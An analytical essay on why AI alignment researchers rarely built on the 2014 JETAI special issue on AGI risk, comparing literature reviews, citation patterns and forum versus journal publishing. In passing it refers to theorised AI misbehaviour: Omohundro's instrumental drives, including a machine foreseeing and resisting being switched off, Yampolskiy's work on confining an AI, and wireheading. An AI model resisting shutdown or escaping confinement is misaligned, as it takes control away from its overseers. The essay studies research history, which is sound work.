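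McLean and colleagues concluded that there was a "dearth" of peer-reviewed literature on the subject. Half of the 16 articles they reviewed were philosophical discussions, and five used modeling. Only three described what the AGI would be used for or what it would do. This bothered the reviewers because most formal methods of risk assessment start from a description of the system's tasks and goals. They also complained that writers used too many terms for the same thing, and they found no articles on defense or health care.

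McLean and colleagues counted 314 sources in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and found that fewer than a third were peer-reviewed journal articles, and that many of those were not directly about AI. They thought policymakers might not take AGI risk seriously if most of the arguments were in books and on websites, because bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed research. Muehlhauser had made a similar case for journals in 2011.

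There is a real shortage of papers, but the review's rules make it look worse. The reviewers excluded conference papers, though they acknowledged that these are the normal way to publish in computer science and are often peer reviewed. They also excluded books, papers posted online, existing reviews, and work solely on the design of an AGI or the date of its arrival. These rules would have excluded the survey by Everitt and colleagues, Bostrom's book, and probably the JETAI papers on GOLEM and on famous predictions. The reviewers also applied the rules inconsistently, since one of the 16 papers, by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, appears in their reference list as a book chapter.

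Even with these exclusions, the special issues were fairly well represented, with three of the 16 articles: Brundage's from 2014, and the *Informatica* papers by Baum and colleagues and by Sotala and Gloor. A fourth, Yampolskiy's paper on confining an AI, was part of the debate over Chalmers's article and appeared in one of the journals' themed issues of the 2010s. The table compares the works cited in the text of the 2018 survey with those in the 2021 review's reference list.

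| Work | Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | McLean and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| JETAI issue, 2014 | 0 of 9 papers | 1 of 9 |
| *Informatica* issue, 2017 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* issue, 2019 | Not yet published | 0 of 10 |
| Hibbard's JAGI paper, 2012 | Cited | Not cited |
| Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", 2008 | Cited | Not cited |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Cited | Cited |

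The two lists share only Bostrom's book and the *Informatica* issue, and the two groups cited different papers from that issue. The alignment researchers cited Jilk's proposed test for how close AGI is, while the safety scientists cited papers on how to estimate its risks and how bad its effects could be. The absence of the 2019 issue is harder to understand, because its theme, artificial superintelligence, was one of the search terms, and it had been out for months when the team ran its search.

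McLean and colleagues also missed the most read paper in the history of JETAI, the journal they were publishing in. Omohundro wrote about "autonomous systems", and neither that phrase nor his title, "Autonomous technology and the greater human good", matches any of their terms for AGI. The title would also have been easy to pass over in a bibliography. His paper would have filled two of the gaps they reported, because it discusses missile defense and military ground robots, and its main example is a machine with an exactly specified task and goal. JETAI had published at least some research on defense in different terms, though the reviewers suggested that such research might be secret or might not focus on risk.

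Of the three special-issue papers they found, they made good use of Baum and colleagues' comparison of Bostrom and Goertzel. It was their main example of how much experts disagree, and they recommended more modeling of the same kind. They were less careful with Brundage's paper. Its entry in their table of risk controls begins with "No hope of machine ethics building on an existing technical core", although Brundage had accepted that machine ethics could make good behavior more likely in some situations.

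## Why did alignment researchers seldom build on these papers?

Alignment researchers knew of most of the people who had written for JETAI. Everitt and colleagues cited eight of the twelve in their 2018 survey, but for other work rather than their JETAI papers. The possible explanations differ on which papers should have done best, so they can be tested, though nine papers are a small sample.

### The same arguments elsewhere

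If researchers ignored the papers because they could find the same arguments elsewhere, they should have built least on the papers with well-known equivalents. Omohundro's paper had the best-known equivalent, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in the same year and includes an argument about instrumental drives.

Brundage reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a year after writing for JETAI. He called it "by far the best work on these issues to date" and thought it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it.

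Omohundro argued for the drives by starting with one machine, the chess robot, and extending the result to most simple goals. Bostrom instead started with the two general claims from his 2012 paper, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that agents with very different goals share certain subgoals. From these he argued that a superintelligence would probably be catastrophic unless its designers chose its final goals with great care.

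Bostrom's version is more useful to someone who wants to cite the argument. A reader of Omohundro's paper can object that a really intelligent machine would see that caring only about chess is silly, and Bostrom answers this objection directly with the orthogonality thesis. He also later examined many ways of controlling a superintelligence, so one book could serve as a reference for most of the subject. But Omohundro had the more vivid example and a more definite plan. Brundage noted that none of Bostrom's better solutions was detailed enough to carry out soon.

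Brundage also listed where people had written about long-term AI risk before the book: conference papers (his example was Omohundro's 2008 paper), wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. He left out journals, although his own JETAI article had come out the year before. He doesn't seem to have done so out of modesty, since he cited a forthcoming chapter of his own in the same review. He gave only one example of each kind, so the omission may mean little, but it suggests that even a contributor did not think of the JETAI issue as a landmark.

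Money may have added to the book's advantage. Brundage mentions that Elon Musk, who had recommended the book, gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million for a center led by Bostrom. People who entered the field then were more likely to start with *Superintelligence* than with a journal few of them had heard of.

Researchers could cite Bostrom's book or Omohundro's own earlier paper instead of his 2014 paper, which explains well why they didn't cite the later one. Such competition explains the reception of the other papers less well. Kornai's argument from Gewirth had no well-known equivalent and drew some of the most detailed responses, as we would expect if competition were the reason. But Ben Goertzel's GOLEM had no close equivalent either, and hardly anyone read about it.

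### From written goals to trained networks

Several JETAI authors imagined a machine with a separately written goal, which today's trained neural networks do not have. If this change explains the neglect, researchers should have stopped reading the papers about written goals but continued to read the others.

| Paper | What the machine needs to have | Use for work on language models |
|---|---|---|
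| Yampolskiy | A reward or utility function to protect | Low, except for protecting the scoring code during training |
| Ben Goertzel | A goal evaluator separate from the program being improved | Low for a single model, higher for software that rewrites itself |
| Potapov and Rodionov | Values attached to states | Low for the formula, higher for the idea of storing what a teacher taught |
| Sandberg | The workings of a particular brain | Low, because a language model copies no brain |
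| Omohundro | A goal, and foresight about being switched off | Lower for the formula, little changed for the basic argument |
| Kornai | The ability to follow a proof and act on it | Little changed |
| Brundage | Moral rules or moral reasoning | Little changed |
| Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Nothing in particular | Unchanged |
| Ted Goertzel | Nothing in particular | Unchanged |

The prediction fails, because the papers at the bottom of the table did no better in the 2018 survey than those at the top. The timing is also wrong, because OpenAI built its first GPT model only in 2018, and the survey from that year still discusses ideal agents with utility functions at length, citing Hibbard as well as Ring and Orseau. Its authors therefore passed over Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel while still interested in the kind of machine the two had written about. The change is a good reason not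 to go back to those papers now, but it can't have caused the earlier neglect.

### Why researchers avoided journals

Alignment researchers have often explained why they prefer to publish outside journals. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka and colleagues (2018) wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but they built a website because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Wei Dai (2019) wrote that his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums. Reading posts in order to comment on them helped him notice what he didn't know and gave him a reason to learn it, and sometimes other people's half-formed ideas led him to a new one.

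Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* stressed the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that most people have already seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference.

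According to a member of its staff, MIRI kept its research private by default to avoid speeding up progress toward superintelligence. As a result, its researchers had fewer publications in which they might have cited other work.

The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. In *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), he cynically suggested that staying out of academic venues creates "a moat around your research" because anyone interested has to come and talk to you. One person who replied thought it much more likely that people found academic formatting and review boring. Another, who had worked on alignment full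 time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas from blog posts and conversations than would have read them in a journal.

All of these are reasons not to publish in journals, but researchers who don't publish in journals can still read them. Publishing on forums instead probably matters because nobody requires forum authors to look for earlier work. A journal referee can ask how a paper differs from earlier work, and one commenter on Krueger's post, who wrote for both journals and forums, thought referees would quickly reject some forum research for repeating work its authors had never heard of. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, also found that sharing ideas quickly across many media had made the field hard for newcomers to survey. People who work this way are likely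 to miss older journal articles.

But alignment researchers didn't miss all of the journal papers. The 2018 survey cites Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" and Hibbard's JAGI paper. It leaves out Armstrong's JETAI paper, even though he posted it on LessWrong, where alignment researchers were most likely to see it. Slow publication was also less of a problem in 2014. A test of the latest language model would be out of date after a year's delay, but an analysis of predictions made since 1950 doesn't age that fast.

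Some alignment researchers now want a journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) argued in *An Alignment Journal* that forums and preprints avoid the delays of peer review but usually lack its quality checks and institutional standing. They hope to publish papers within about a month of submission. In a later post about the new Alignment Journal, its founders complained that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. They plan to pay most referees between $500 and $2,000 a paper.

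### Standing and access

JETAI had little prestige, as its low impact factor suggests, but that probably isn't why alignment researchers seldom built on these papers. They regularly cited papers from the AGI Conference, a small specialist meeting, including Omohundro's from 2008 and Ring and Orseau's from 2011.

Prestige may have mattered more to academics outside the field, but many of them distrusted the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Publishing the papers in a better-known journal might have reduced this distrust a little, if one had accepted them.

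Paywalls could also have kept readers away, especially those without a university library, but at least three of the nine papers were free: Omohundro's, Armstrong's, and Potapov and Rodionov's. Potapov and Rodionov had posted theirs in 2013 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. Everitt and colleagues cited none of the three. Lack of access is least likely to explain why they left out Potapov and Rodionov's paper, because AI researchers use arXiv all the time.

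Newer guides to the field are unlikely to correct the neglect. In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of very powerful AI, but they aimed for full coverage only from 2016 on. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* covers about 3,000 papers. A researcher started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model pick out and summarize the ones on AI safety. The starting date excludes JETAI's 2014 issue on AGI risk, and the method also underrepresents papers without a copy on arXiv.

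### Too little to build on

Perhaps the papers contained too little for other researchers to build on. If so, they should have built most often on the papers that had a theorem, an experiment or a precisely stated problem.

The Alignment Journal has published a useful test of this. The journal seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". It also welcomes refutations and failed attempts at formalization, if the author can explain the failure. It normally declines surveys "without deep synthesis" and essays that propose an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

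Four of the JETAI papers would have a fair chance:

- Potapov and Rodionov had a formula and experiments.
- Kornai stated exactly what somebody would have to prove.
- Omohundro's argument was definite enough for critics to show which assumptions it depends on.
- Armstrong and colleagues made a claim about experts that Katja Grace could check against the data and show to be mistaken.

The others would have more trouble. Ben Goertzel had hoped for a theorem but had only an informal argument. Ted Goertzel predicted dependence on strong AI but did not say how to measure it. Brundage and Sandberg wrote mainly about ethics, which the journal is unlikely to review for now. Yampolskiy collected many defenses and objections but did not define an agent that others could analyze.

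Yampolskiy's case is the best evidence that precision mattered. He and Hibbard wrote about the same problem within two years of each other, and Yampolskiy covered more of it. But Hibbard gave an equation for the agent's utility and an inequality to show why the agent would not change its goal, so later researchers could state his assumptions and see what happens without them. Yampolskiy's list of defenses that might fail gave them much less to build on. Kornai's paper, which states its problem precisely, also fits this pattern.

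Potapov and Rodionov's paper is an exception, because it had both mathematics and experiments and the survey still omitted it. Perhaps nobody extended their method because their test worlds were tiny and, by 2018, researchers had other ways to learn a reward function from people's actions and choices. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a different kind of exception, because it became a standard reference even though its arguments are mostly in words. It gave readers an organized account of a whole subject, which can be as useful as a theorem. Yampolskiy tried to do this for wireheading, but Everitt and colleagues could go straight to the papers he had surveyed.

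Most benchmarks and many evaluations of models would fail the Alignment Journal's test, but alignment researchers use and cite such work constantly. Precision probably helped a paper about ideal agents get cited, but papers could also be cited for other reasons.

### Influence that citations miss

The special issue may have had influence that citations don't show, because ideas also spread through people, talks and books. This is plausible in alignment research. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Few of them are likely to have cited the fan fiction in a paper.

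The people behind the JETAI issue were also close to the people behind *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had helped to organize the 2012 conference, so he could easily have heard the papers' arguments before his book came out. In his review, Brundage illustrated the danger of machines that follow instructions literally with a remark Armstrong had made to a newspaper, that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Yampolskiy had made nearly the same point in JETAI, with cocaine and Ecstasy as the drugs in his example. A reader could learn the idea from Brundage's review without learning that the journal had published it.

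However, this is better evidence for the influence of the authors than of their papers. Omohundro had been giving talks about the chess robot since 2008 and had outlined his plan for provably safe systems by 2012. Both ideas would probably have spread just as far if JETAI had never published the issue. To show that the papers had a hidden influence, somebody would have to find an idea that first appeared in one of them and was later used without credit. Kornai's call for a computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument is the best candidate for an original idea that others took up, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller credited him for it.
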